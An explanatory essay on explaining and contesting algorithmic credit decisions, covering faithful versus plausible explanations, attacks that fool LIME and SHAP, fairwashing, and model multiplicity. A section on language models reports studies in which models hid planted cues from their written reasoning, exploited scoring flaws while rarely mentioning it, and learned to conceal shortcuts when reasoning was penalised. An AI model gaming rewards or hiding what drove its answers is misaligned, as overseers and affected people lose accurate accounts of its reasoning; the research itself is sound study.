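One reply is that the law tests the reasons people give. Courts compare officials' reasons with the record, as they did with Ross's, and hold officials to the reasons they first wrote down. An appeal court can also review the legal argument in a judge's opinion, whatever the judge's private motives. An applicant who receives only a score has no comparable argument to test.

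Others, including Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in 2022, have argued that some situations justify holding an algorithm to a higher standard than a person. One reason for doing so is scale, since a prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants at one branch, while a bureau's model can affect applicants to every lender that buys its scores. People can also usually guess what a human official might have misunderstood, but a model may rely on a pattern that would never occur to them.

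A model also has a practical advantage over a loan officer, because the operator can run it again with Ana's true income and see what changes. The operator can't repeat an interview with the officer in the same state of mind as before. Requiring this test for a model isn't unfair merely because an officer can't be tested the same way, especially when the test takes the operator almost no effort.

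The objection succeeds against demands for a complete account of how a model works, but most of the legal duties described here don't require one. Regulation B requires the lender to give specific principal reasons for refusing a loan, whether a person or a scoring system made the decision.

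## Whether an explanation must be faithful

Regulation B requires American lenders to give reasons based on the factors their models scored, and the Court of Justice requires EU controllers to explain the procedure they "actually applied". Both rules are based on the assumption that an explanation must be true to the system to help anyone contest a decision. That assumption holds for some challenges but not all, and faithfulness is difficult to enforce against an organisation that would rather avoid a dispute.

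### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that researchers often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output.

Suppose instead that the bureau has Ana's income right, but its model uses only an applicant's postcode and length of credit history. Ana scores 540 and needs 600. She would have scored 610 with a typical postcode, but only 570 with a typical credit history. The lender tells her it refused her because of a "short credit history". Ana finds this plausible, because she is young and has had one credit card. But the explanation is not very faithful, since a typical credit history would not have got her the loan and a typical postcode would.

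Ana can't discover this by thinking about the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't judge faithfulness from how good an explanation seems, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Somebody has to test the model, for example with an erasure test, in which a researcher removes the factors the explanation presents as important and checks whether the output changes. In Ana's case, the lender would still refuse her if it replaced her credit history with a typical one.

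Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it always loses something, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful one. They want researchers to establish when an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use. The lender's letter is partly faithful, because Ana's short history did lower her score, but it isn't faithful enough for someone who has to decide what to dispute.

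### The argument for faithfulness

The case for requiring faithful explanations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A challenge can succeed only if it addresses the real ground of the decision.
2. An unfaithful explanation gives the person a different ground.
3. So a person who relies on an unfaithful explanation will challenge the wrong thing.

Ana might spend a month finding records of an old student loan that show a longer credit history. The bureau adds the loan to her file, her score rises to 570, and the lender refuses her again. She may now believe that the refusal was right. If she had known about the postcode, she could have asked why the bureau marks down everyone in her district and whether that is lawful. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) adds that an organisation could devise a false explanation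 to make its decision impossible to contest.

A good objection to the first premise is that some reviewers decide afresh, as they do in many appeals. A loan officer could set the score aside and use Ana's bank statements and employment contract to work out whether she can afford the loan. Neither of them would need to know why the model scored her badly. But the objection holds only if the reviewer is independent of the first decision. If the officer starts from the score, or orders a new one from the same bureau, the postcode counts against Ana again. Even if a fresh review led to approval, it wouldn't reveal that the postcode mattered, so her neighbours would remain at a disadvantage.

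A person can also challenge a stated reason on its merits, whatever caused the output. Ana could argue that her credit history is long enough, or that the lender approved people with shorter ones. This works well against an American agency, because under *Chenery* the agency must defend the reason it gave. An agency that gives an unfaithful reason may lose if that reason fails. A private lender is usually freer to give Ana a second reason after she disproves the first, and it can draw many reasons from a model with 40 variables.

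The double-standard objection can also be raised against the second premise. The reasons people give for their decisions are often rationalisations too, yet appeals against human decisions still work. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes how people choose a few causes that suit an explanation's purpose and manage the impression they make. But people who contest human decisions can often question the official and read the file, whereas Ana has only one letter.

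An explanation can be faithful without being complete, which answers the remaining objection that a faithful account may be as unreadable as the formula in Dun & Bradstreet. For example, a true explanation can be as short as "With a typical postcode you would have scored 610".

This reply has a drawback, because whoever shortens the account decides what to leave out. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) argues that explanations highlighting a few factors have to be partial for the reader's sake, and that this gives the decision-maker a power lawmakers largely didn't anticipate.

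The argument therefore supports requiring a faithful explanation for some challenges, but not all. It is convincing when no independent person will decide again and nothing holds the organisation to its stated reason, which is the usual position of someone refused by a private company. It is also convincing when the complaint is about what caused the decision.

### Which grounds for challenge need it

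A person's record is more useful than any explanation for finding wrong data. An explanation reveals a false entry only if it mentions that entry. Huang and Grote argue that a bank could catch such errors much more reliably by showing applicants their records and asking whether they are correct. Faithfulness matters later, when the applicant has to show that the error affected the result.

Someone who alleges a wrong inference has a greater need for a faithful explanation. Yaojun, the vegan with thalassemia, needs to know that the hospital's model relied on his diet before he can explain why the usual link between diet and fatigue doesn't apply to him. If the hospital told him instead that the prediction came from his sleeping habits, he would have no reason to mention his iron levels. He could still dispute the prediction without any explanation if he had independent medical evidence that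 it was wrong.

Faithfulness matters most when someone complains that a decision relied on an unlawful factor, because the complaint is a claim about what caused the decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder. Behm's case rested on the claim that an algorithm used personality tests that were irrelevant to the jobs and screened out people with certain mental health conditions. The claim is true only if he would have got an interview with better test results. If an employer had cited his lack of experience instead, he might never have thought about the tests.

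A person who objects to the rule behind a decision needs a faithful statement of that rule, but often needs to know little about their own case. British students could object to the A-level algorithm's use of schools' past results because the exam regulator had published how the algorithm worked.

People who complain of unfair procedure may not need an explanation of the model. The Houston teachers and the Idaho Medicaid recipients based their complaints on being unable to examine the calculation. But people who make such complaints do need a truthful account of the procedure, such as how long a loan officer spent on the file.

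### How LIME and SHAP explain a score

Many organisations use models that are too complicated to read, and they produce explanations afterwards with a separate program. Researchers call these post-hoc explanations. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known programs, change the model's inputs and observe how its outputs change, so they don't need access to the inside of the model.

LIME would explain Ana's score in these steps:

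1. It makes many altered copies of her record by adding random changes to the entries.
2. It runs each copy through the bureau's model and notes the result.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are close to her real record.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few factors, that imitates the model for records like hers.
5. It presents the weights in that formula as the explanation.

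LIME looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g). Here *f* is the bureau's model, *x′* is an altered copy of Ana's record, π(x′) measures how close the copy is to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

SHAP uses an idea from game theory to divide the gap between Ana's score and a reference score among the factors. Suppose an applicant with a typical postcode and a typical credit history scores 620, and Ana scores 540. Ana's postcode lowers the score by 50 points if SHAP changes the postcode first (from 620 to 570), and by 70 points if it changes the credit history first (from 610 to 540). SHAP takes the average, 60. The same calculation gives 20 points for her credit history. Together they make up the whole gap of 80 points, and the postcode is the main reason for it.

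### How an operator can deceive LIME and SHAP

Both programs rely on how the model treats artificial records, which a dishonest operator can exploit. These altered copies of real records can be implausible. For example, one may describe a 20-year-old who has spent 25 years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to distinguish such copies from real records. They used it to send records that looked real to a discriminatory model and the rest to a harmless one. Real people therefore got discriminatory decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly tested the harmless model.

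The tests used data on 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory models relied only on race or, for the loan applicants, sex. In the simplest version of the attack, LIME ranked an innocuous factor first for every defendant and community in the test data, and for 91 per cent of the loan applicants. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP, where it moved the sensitive factor out of first place for all the communities, 84 per cent of the defendants and 85 per cent of the loan applicants.

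The experiment shows that this deception is possible, but it doesn't show that lenders practise it. An operator would have to commit fraud, and anyone who read the code could find the detector. The models that deceived LIME did not deceive SHAP. Those that deceived SHAP agreed with the original discriminatory model in only 75 to 91 per cent of cases, so they made some unintended decisions.

An operator can also leave its model alone and look for a flattering explanation. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, coined the title word for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. Their program generates short lists of if-then rules that imitate an unfair model, and it searches for lists with a low value of

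(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × length.

Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. In the program, a higher β gives more weight to making the list look fair, and a higher λ gives more weight to keeping it short. The operator then chooses a list to present as the explanation.

One of their models used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In a hypothetical group of people suing, it favoured men over women by 13 percentage points. The best list of rules showed a gap of only 5.8 points and still agreed with the model on 90.8 per cent of the group. On data about reoffending in Florida, the program reduced the apparent gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, with rules that agreed with the model in 74.8 per cent of cases.

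A single complainant is easier to deceive than a group, because the rules only have to reproduce that person's outcome and look fair among similar people. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women with unfavourable predictions. When they gave fairness the most weight, they found rules for every woman that produced the right outcome and showed no gap between men and women among similar people. By contrast, rules fitted to a whole group tended to match the model slightly less well on people outside it. Complainants who compare their explanations therefore have a better chance of noticing a false one than someone who sees only their own.

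### Choosing among defensible explanations

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as an applicant disputing a refusal. In an adversarial setting, an organisation can mislead people without tampering with anything. Experts would accept many methods of generating explanations, so the organisation can choose one that gives the explanation it wants.

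SHAP, for example, needs a set of people to compare Ana with. If the bureau compares her with all applicants, her postcode accounts for 60 of the 80 points. If it compares her only with people in her district, who all share her postcode, the postcode accounts for none of the gap. The typical person there scores 570, and SHAP attributes the whole 30-point gap to Ana's credit history. The bureau could then give her "short credit history" as the reason after using a standard tool correctly, and could even defend the comparison as a fair one between neighbours.

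Bordt and colleagues showed how much such choices can change an explanation. Four explanation programs explained the same prediction by the same model very differently. On a medical dataset, two models made the same prediction for 94 per cent of patients, yet SHAP could explain a shared prediction differently for each model. On another dataset, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell from its explanations of a model trained on random labels, which suggests that an explanation can look sensible even when the model has learned nothing useful.

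They conclude that a complicated model usually has no unique true reason for a decision. This seems to undermine the demand for faithfulness mainly when the question is how much each factor contributed, because an explanation can't match a reason that doesn't exist. Whether Ana would have scored at least 600 with a typical postcode still has a definite answer, which the bureau can find by running the model.

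A problem with counterfactual explanations of this kind is that many of them are true of the same decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in German credit data on 20 characteristics, using a common type of model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough.

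Huang and Grote argue that giving people the main reason isn't enough. In their example, an employer's model would have selected Kenji if he had one more year of experience, but it would also have selected him if he were white. Experience may be the main reason by any technical measure, but Kenji is still entitled to object that his race made a difference. To complain about an unlawful factor, he needs to be able to ask about that factor and get a true answer, and the employer shouldn't be able to choose a different factor to explain instead.

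Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner who can run the model ignore the organisation's explanations and test the decisions directly. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes extending this power to the people affected. They would have a right to rerun a decision with changed inputs and use the results in an appeal, without seeing inside the model.

### New attacks and defences

Later research has made deception easier in some ways and easier to detect in others. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2025 attack called stealthy sampling, which manipulates the set of nearby records that LIME uses. The operator can show one set to an auditor and another to the person affected, so a regulator and Ana could receive conflicting explanations of the same score. The survey also reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when outsiders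 can see all of a model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) adds an attack on both SHAP and measures of a model's fairness.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against attacks on LIME and SHAP. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack by Slack and colleagues to see whether measures of explanation quality can detect it. One measure, AXE, always gave the correct explanation a better score than the manipulated ones.

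These defences could help a regulator that suspects fraud. They do little to stop an operator from picking the most convenient of several legitimate explanations, and an applicant who has only one letter can't use them. Freiesleben and colleagues find that counterfactual explanations, LIME and a related method called Anchors are of limited value for contesting decisions even when no one manipulates them.

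### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the problem by using models simple enough for people to understand without a separate explanation. Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model perfectly would be just as complicated.

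One of Rudin's example models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. Rudin reports that the model is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used. A 19-year-old man with no record could see at once that his age and sex had determined the prediction, and could object to their use.

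Aïvodji and colleagues adapted CORELS, the program that produced this model, for fairwashing. The two lists of rules might look equally clear, but Rudin's rules make the predictions, while the fairwashed rules only imitate the model that makes them. Someone who receives a simple rule from an operator should therefore ask whether the operator uses it to make decisions.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking claims of interpretability on trust. Attention weights indicate how strongly a language model draws on each word, and researchers treated them as a built-in explanation until studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Bordt and colleagues expected simple models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings.

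Rudin's proposal also has practical limits. A short list of rules can't match faces or assess a written job application. A simple model may rely on the same questionable factors as a complicated one, and if the bureau kept it secret, Ana would be no better off. Still, the proposal suits credit scoring well, because the data fit in a table and lenders have long used scorecards. With a scorecard, a regulator can check a stated reason by looking up the points. An operator that chooses a complicated model for such a task should have to show that the extra accuracy is worth losing this check.

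### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any decision. A lender might use one to draft a letter explaining another model's score. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this arrangement in 2020, because a text generator trained on example explanations learns to be plausible but isn't guaranteed to be faithful. The lender might instead ask the language model to assess Ana's application and write out its reasoning step by step. That text could record how the model reached its recommendation, but it could also leave out factors that influenced it.

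Miles Turpin and colleagues tested in 2023 whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 gave faithful explanations of their answers. They planted a cue in the prompt, for example by suggesting an answer or arranging the sample questions so that the correct option was always "A". The cues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The models justified the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue. The researchers also asked questions about two people from different social groups and swapped the evidence between them. Sometimes a model still chose the person who fitted a stereotype and cited different evidence for the choice.

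Newer systems, known as reasoning models, write out long reasoning before they answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) applied Turpin's method to them and found that they described the influence of a cue considerably more often than ordinary models did. A 2025 study by Anthropic found that reasoning models still left out such influences in most cases. Its researchers asked the same questions with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In a separate test, models learned to exploit flaws in how a task awarded points. They did so more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

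Later studies suggest that whether a model discloses an influence on its answer depends heavily on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the final answer can also differ from the reasoning before it. This difference matters to applicants, who will normally receive a letter and never see the model's reasoning.

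Some researchers think that tests with hints make models look less faithful than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) claims that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is reasonable, since any summary leaves something out. But an omission can make a decision as hard to contest as a falsehood would. If a language model marks Ana down for her postcode and writes only about her credit history, she loses the chance to challenge the use of her postcode, even if everything it wrote is accurate.

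*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its behaviour. On average it does, so the explanations contain information about the model. But about 7 per cent of the explanations from leading models, including GPT-5.2, led every predictor to the wrong answer. For two small open models, the figure was about 15 per cent. If 7 per cent of a lender's 10,000 refusal letters were this misleading, 700 people would understand the lender's model less well than if they had received no explanation.

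Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good mark without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

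In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run, unconnected with any released model, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. Google cites the result to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A lender could cause the same problem if it trained a model to write refusal letters that attract fewer complaints. If applicants object whenever a letter mentions their postcode, the model may learn to stop mentioning postcodes but keep using them.

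The lender can check whether Ana's postcode affects the model's recommendation by submitting her application again with a different postcode. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the lender would have to run each version many times. If the model recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs with her own postcode and in 40 of 100 with one across the river, the postcode is influencing the recommendation, even if every letter the model drafts is about her credit history.

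## What evidence can show that a decision was wrong

Even if the lender explains its refusal truthfully, Ana still has to show that it should have decided differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that counterfactual explanations could help people do this. In their example, an applicant who learns that a low income led to a refusal can object that the lender's income data are inaccurate or incomplete. A company may hold tens of thousands of items of data about one person, and the GDPR's right to correct data doesn't oblige it to say which ones affected the decision. A counterfactual explanation identifies some that did, so the person doesn't have to check them all.

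Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, pointed out that this example is about wrong or missing data. It doesn't show how a counterfactual would help someone who accepts the data but disputes what the model inferred from them. Freiesleben and colleagues address that harder problem, starting by defining what it means for a decision to be wrong.

### Three versions of the decision

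Their definitions start from the decision-maker's own aim. Suppose Ana's lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let a decision of 1 mean approval and 0 refusal. The normatively correct decision, *d\**, simply matches the truth:

*d\** = *y*

"Normatively" here refers to the aim the lender has set itself, whether or not that aim is morally good.

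Nobody can observe *y* when the application arrives. The lender has to rely on features such as income and debts, written *x*, and on a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau), which expresses how likely repayment must be before it will lend. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with features *x* repays. The epistemically correct decision, *d*, is the one those features warrant:

*d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise

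The lender doesn't know *p* either. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and a record of the applicant's features, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. The actual decision, *d̂*, uses both:

*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A lender can translate a credit score into an estimated probability of repayment. Suppose the cut-off score of 600 corresponds to 0.80 and Ana's score of 540 to 0.76. Suppose also that the bureau could have used either of two other models that are just as accurate overall.

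| Model | Data | Estimated probability | Decision at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau's model | As recorded | 0.76 | Refuse |
| Second model | As recorded | 0.81 | Approve |
| Third model | As recorded | 0.83 | Approve |
| Bureau's model | Income corrected | 0.82 | Approve |

If a lender approves someone with a 95 per cent chance of repaying, who then loses their job and defaults, the decision was epistemically correct, because the evidence supported it, but normatively incorrect, because the borrower didn't repay. Ana's refusal may be normatively incorrect too, but nobody can observe whether she would have repaid the loan, so she has to argue mainly about how likely she was to repay it.

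Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four things that a person might establish, from the strongest to the weakest:

- Normative contestability. The actual decision differs from *d\**. Ana would have repaid.
- Epistemic contestability. The actual decision differs from the one her true features warrant. Her real chance of repaying is above 0.80.
- Somewhere contestability. The model decides wrongly about at least one possible applicant whose features lie within a small distance, ε (epsilon), of Ana's recorded features.
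- Somewhere inaccuracy. The model's estimated probability is wrong for at least one such applicant, even if the resulting decision is right.

If the recorded data are correct, an epistemically contestable decision is also somewhere contestable, and a model that decides wrongly somewhere nearby must be inaccurate there. Neither implication holds in reverse. Most models are inaccurate somewhere, so proving that the lender's model is inaccurate somewhere gives the lender little reason to change its decision about Ana.

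### How intuition turns an explanation into an objection

An explanation describes what a model does. To judge whether the model should do it, people usually compare the description with their existing knowledge, which Selbst and Barocas call intuition. In one of their examples, a medical model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma had gone to hospital sooner and received faster treatment. But anyone who knew a little about the two conditions could see that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia. In another example, LIME showed that a model was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

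Selbst and Barocas consider intuition powerful but dangerous. It works well when a pattern is obviously sensible or obviously absurd, but people often use machine learning because it finds patterns nobody expected. They discuss a finding that employees who had installed a different web browser stayed longer in their jobs. One could easily explain this by saying that such people make active choices, but that explanation may be false. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how and why they built a model, so that others don't have to rely on intuition alone.

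Freiesleben and colleagues credit Selbst and Barocas with the most detailed account of how explanations could support a challenge. Selbst and Barocas worried that intuitions may be mistaken. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even if an intuition is sound, an explanation that conflicts with it doesn't show that the model misjudged the person.

### Why an error nearby is not enough

A common intuition is that very similar people should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. If both requests should get the same answer, the model got one of them wrong, but the mistake could be the approval.

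The example illustrates the logic but doesn't show how lenders' models usually behave. The model was right about 68 per cent of the test cases, and since 700 of the 1,000 people in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

A simplified case, adapted from one of their counterexamples, shows that when a model treats two similar people differently, the mistake can be the approval rather than the refusal. Suppose applicants differ only in a feature *x* between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment equals *x*, and the approval threshold is 0.5. A faulty model estimates the probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An applicant with *x* = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, which is the correct decision, since the true probability is only 0.2. A neighbour with *x* = 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved.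 The refused applicant is right that the model treats two similar people inconsistently, but the wrong decision was to approve the neighbour, whose true probability of repayment is only 0.26.

People also expect some features to work in one direction. For example, a higher income should never lower an applicant's chances. LIME can reveal a conflict with this expectation, because its simple formula shows whether a feature raises or lowers the estimate near the applicant. In the same simplified case, someone with *x* = 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8, and LIME would correctly report that a higher *x* lowers it. That proves some nearby estimates are wrong. But the model approves everyone within 0.1 of this applicant, and all of them have a true probability above 0.5, so this kind of conflict can occur even when all the nearby decisions are correct.

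A third kind of intuition is that certain facts determine what the decision should be. Suppose lenders should approve anyone whose savings exceed the loan. Anchors, a method that looks for conditions that nearly guarantee the model's decision for similar records, might show that the model refuses almost everyone with a short credit history. If enough similar applicants have a short history but savings that exceed the loan, the model must be wrong about some of them. But an applicant with a short history and no savings can't conclude from this that the model is wrong about her.

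If the applicant has the savings and the rule is correct, the refusal was wrong. The rule and a bank statement are enough to prove this, so the Anchors explanation adds nothing.

These results are about reversing a decision. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to start a review, meaning evidence of a serious possibility of error. An applicant who shows that they would have been approved if they had asked for slightly more money has surely met that standard. A lender that receives such a complaint should look into it, though it may find that the refusal was right.

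### Equally accurate models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by the lender's own standards, can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. A prediction can depend on the developer's choice of model type, settings and training data, and even on the random numbers used to start training. Researchers call the models that perform about equally well the Rashomon set.

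Good models can give the same person very different scores. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites research in which risk scores varied by more than 10 per cent for at least 82 per cent of the people in each of three datasets. But many good models may still mostly agree. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case calculations suggest, because it depends on how much the models' predictions overlap.

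Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask how a decision-maker can justify an unfavourable decision when an equally accurate model would have treated the person better. Freiesleben and colleagues turn this worry into a formula. If a developer draws a model at random from those its selection process could produce, then

P(*d̂* ≠ *d*) ≥ min{P(*d̂* = 1), P(*d̂* = 0)}

The left side is the probability that the model decides wrongly about this person, given her features. The right side is the share of models that approve her or the share that refuse her, whichever is smaller. In Ana's case, one model refuses and two approve, so at least a third of the models are wrong about her. The share is a third if approval is correct and two thirds if refusal is correct.

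Ana can't conclude from the one third that this refusal has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, because the figure is a minimum for a model drawn at random. Three models are also a small sample, which tends to underestimate that minimum. The formula is valid only if the recorded features are true. Ana's recorded income of €1,100 a month is wrong, so the three models gave conflicting results for an applicant with a different income from hers. She should ask for all three to be run again with her real income. The lender may also have a good reason to trust its own model more than the others.

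It also isn't clear what the lender should do about the disagreement. It would approve Ana if it followed the majority of the models, but refuse her if it averaged their scores, because the average of 0.76, 0.81 and 0.83 is exactly 0.80 and the lender requires more than 0.80. The disagreement is a strong reason to review her case, but a weaker reason to approve her without a review.

### Who computes the alternative models

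Ana can't train credit models, and the bureau doesn't want to produce evidence against itself. It might train a hundred models and report only those that agree with its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the alternative models drawn at random from plausible, well-performing ones, without regard to the affected person's features.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the provider build a tool containing the alternative models and that the operator run it on each person. The tool would report a conflict ratio, the share of models that disagree with the majority, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. Ana's ratio is one third. If the ratio is high, the operator should have a person consider the case instead of relying on automation alone.

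Frohnapfel and colleagues base the provider's part on the AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems to include accuracy for "specific persons". But the Act's wording continues "or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that figures for groups are enough. These requirements start in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that what they ask of operators goes further than the Act.

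*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) warns that training many copies of a model can be an unreasonable burden for a company. It mentions Monte Carlo dropout as an approximation that needs less computation. This method randomly switches off parts of a single neural network and records how its predictions change. For simpler models, the burden may be modest. On data about American defendants, Frohnapfel and colleagues found conflicting predictions for about 48 per cent of people with only 500 decision trees, compared with 52 per cent with the complete set of more than two million.

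The way a provider produces the alternatives matters more than their number. In experiments on US census survey data, many conflicts between models appeared only when the researchers varied the training data as well as the settings. A provider could therefore make its system look more dependable than it is by varying only the settings. An applicant could make it look less dependable than it is by counting less accurate models as equally good. In the census experiment, the best model was right 77.6 per cent of the time, and the researchers included models up to ten percentage points less accurate. A lender could fairly object that the decisions of a model that much worse are irrelevant.

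A disagreement between models matters less if the loan officer gives the score little weight. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on multiplicity has generally not tested whether differences between models affect people's decisions. An applicant whose case went to a loan officer would also need evidence that the disagreement affected the officer's decision.

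### What multiplicity means for people who were accepted

The same disagreement affects approved applicants. Suppose another applicant got a loan because the bureau's model gave him 0.81, while the other two models gave him 0.77 and 0.79. His conflict ratio is also one third, and the other two models would have refused him, but he has no reason to complain.

If only refused applicants contest, the lender's policy becomes more lenient than the one it chose. Suppose all the models approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, all refuse 250, and they disagree about the other 150. The model in use approves 80 of those 150 and refuses 70. If all 70 object and the lender reverses each refusal, it makes 750 loans instead of 680. In effect, it now lends to anyone whom at least one model would approve, which will probably lead to more defaults.

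The lender could instead send all 150 cases to a loan officer before deciding. That treats both groups equally, but some of the 80 who would have got a loan immediately will wait and then be turned down. The conflict is greater when the number of places is fixed, because an employer with ten jobs can't accept another applicant without rejecting someone else.

Using a single model for everyone would make decisions consistent, but it would also give a person the same outcome everywhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) treats this repetition as a concern alongside arbitrary model choice. If three lenders each used a different one of the three models in the table, two of them would lend to Ana even with the wrong income on file. If all three bought the same bureau's score, she would get 0.76 and a refusal from each.

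### Proving that the data were wrong

Ana's best evidence is the last row of the table. With her real income, the bureau's own model gives her 0.82, above the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues show that a decision was epistemically incorrect if true data would have changed it and the model decides correctly when it has true data.

The condition that the model decides correctly is strong, but the lender can hardly deny it without questioning the model it uses to refuse people. Ana can use this condition in her argument against the lender without having any opinion about the model.

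She does need someone to rerun the model, since a payslip proves her income but not the 0.82 estimate. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let people submit a limited set of alternative inputs and see the resulting estimates. If the corrected income had raised her estimate only to 0.79, the recorded income would still have been wrong, but the error wouldn't have justified a reversal. The argument also depends on all of her true features, not only the one she wants to correct. If the file also left out a debt, the lender could add it before rerunning the model, and her estimate might fall back to 0.78.

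If Ana's file is short, she can find the error by reading it. Wachter and colleagues' argument for counterfactuals is stronger when the file is too long for anyone to read. The bureau could then first show her the entries that most affected the result and let her request the rest.

### Evidence the model never saw

Now suppose the income on file is correct and the model's estimate is right, so 76 in 100 people with Ana's recorded features repay. Ana has paid her rent on time for nine years, but the model has no entry for rent. Suppose 85 in 100 people with the same features and a similar rent record repay.

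Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence. If *E* stands for the additional feature and *e* for Ana's rent record, then

P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*) ≤ τ, but P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *E* = *e*) > τ

Her chance of repaying is at or below the threshold based only on the information the model had, but above it once the lender also considers her rent. The refusal was justified by the information the lender had, but not by all the information now available. A person can make this kind of challenge without accusing the lender or the bureau of any mistake.

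The argument draws support from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Further support comes from a proof that the best possible predictions from more information lead to no more wrong decisions, on average, than the best possible predictions from less. If every wrong decision counts the same, this result holds when the decision threshold is 0.5 but can fail when it is 0.80.

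Suppose 200 applicants each have an 82 per cent chance of repaying, as far as the lender can tell. It approves them all, and 36 default. With rent records, the lender can divide the same applicants into 100 with a 78 per cent chance and 100 with an 86 per cent chance. It now refuses the first group, 78 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 14 of whom default. The number of wrong decisions rises from 36 to 92.

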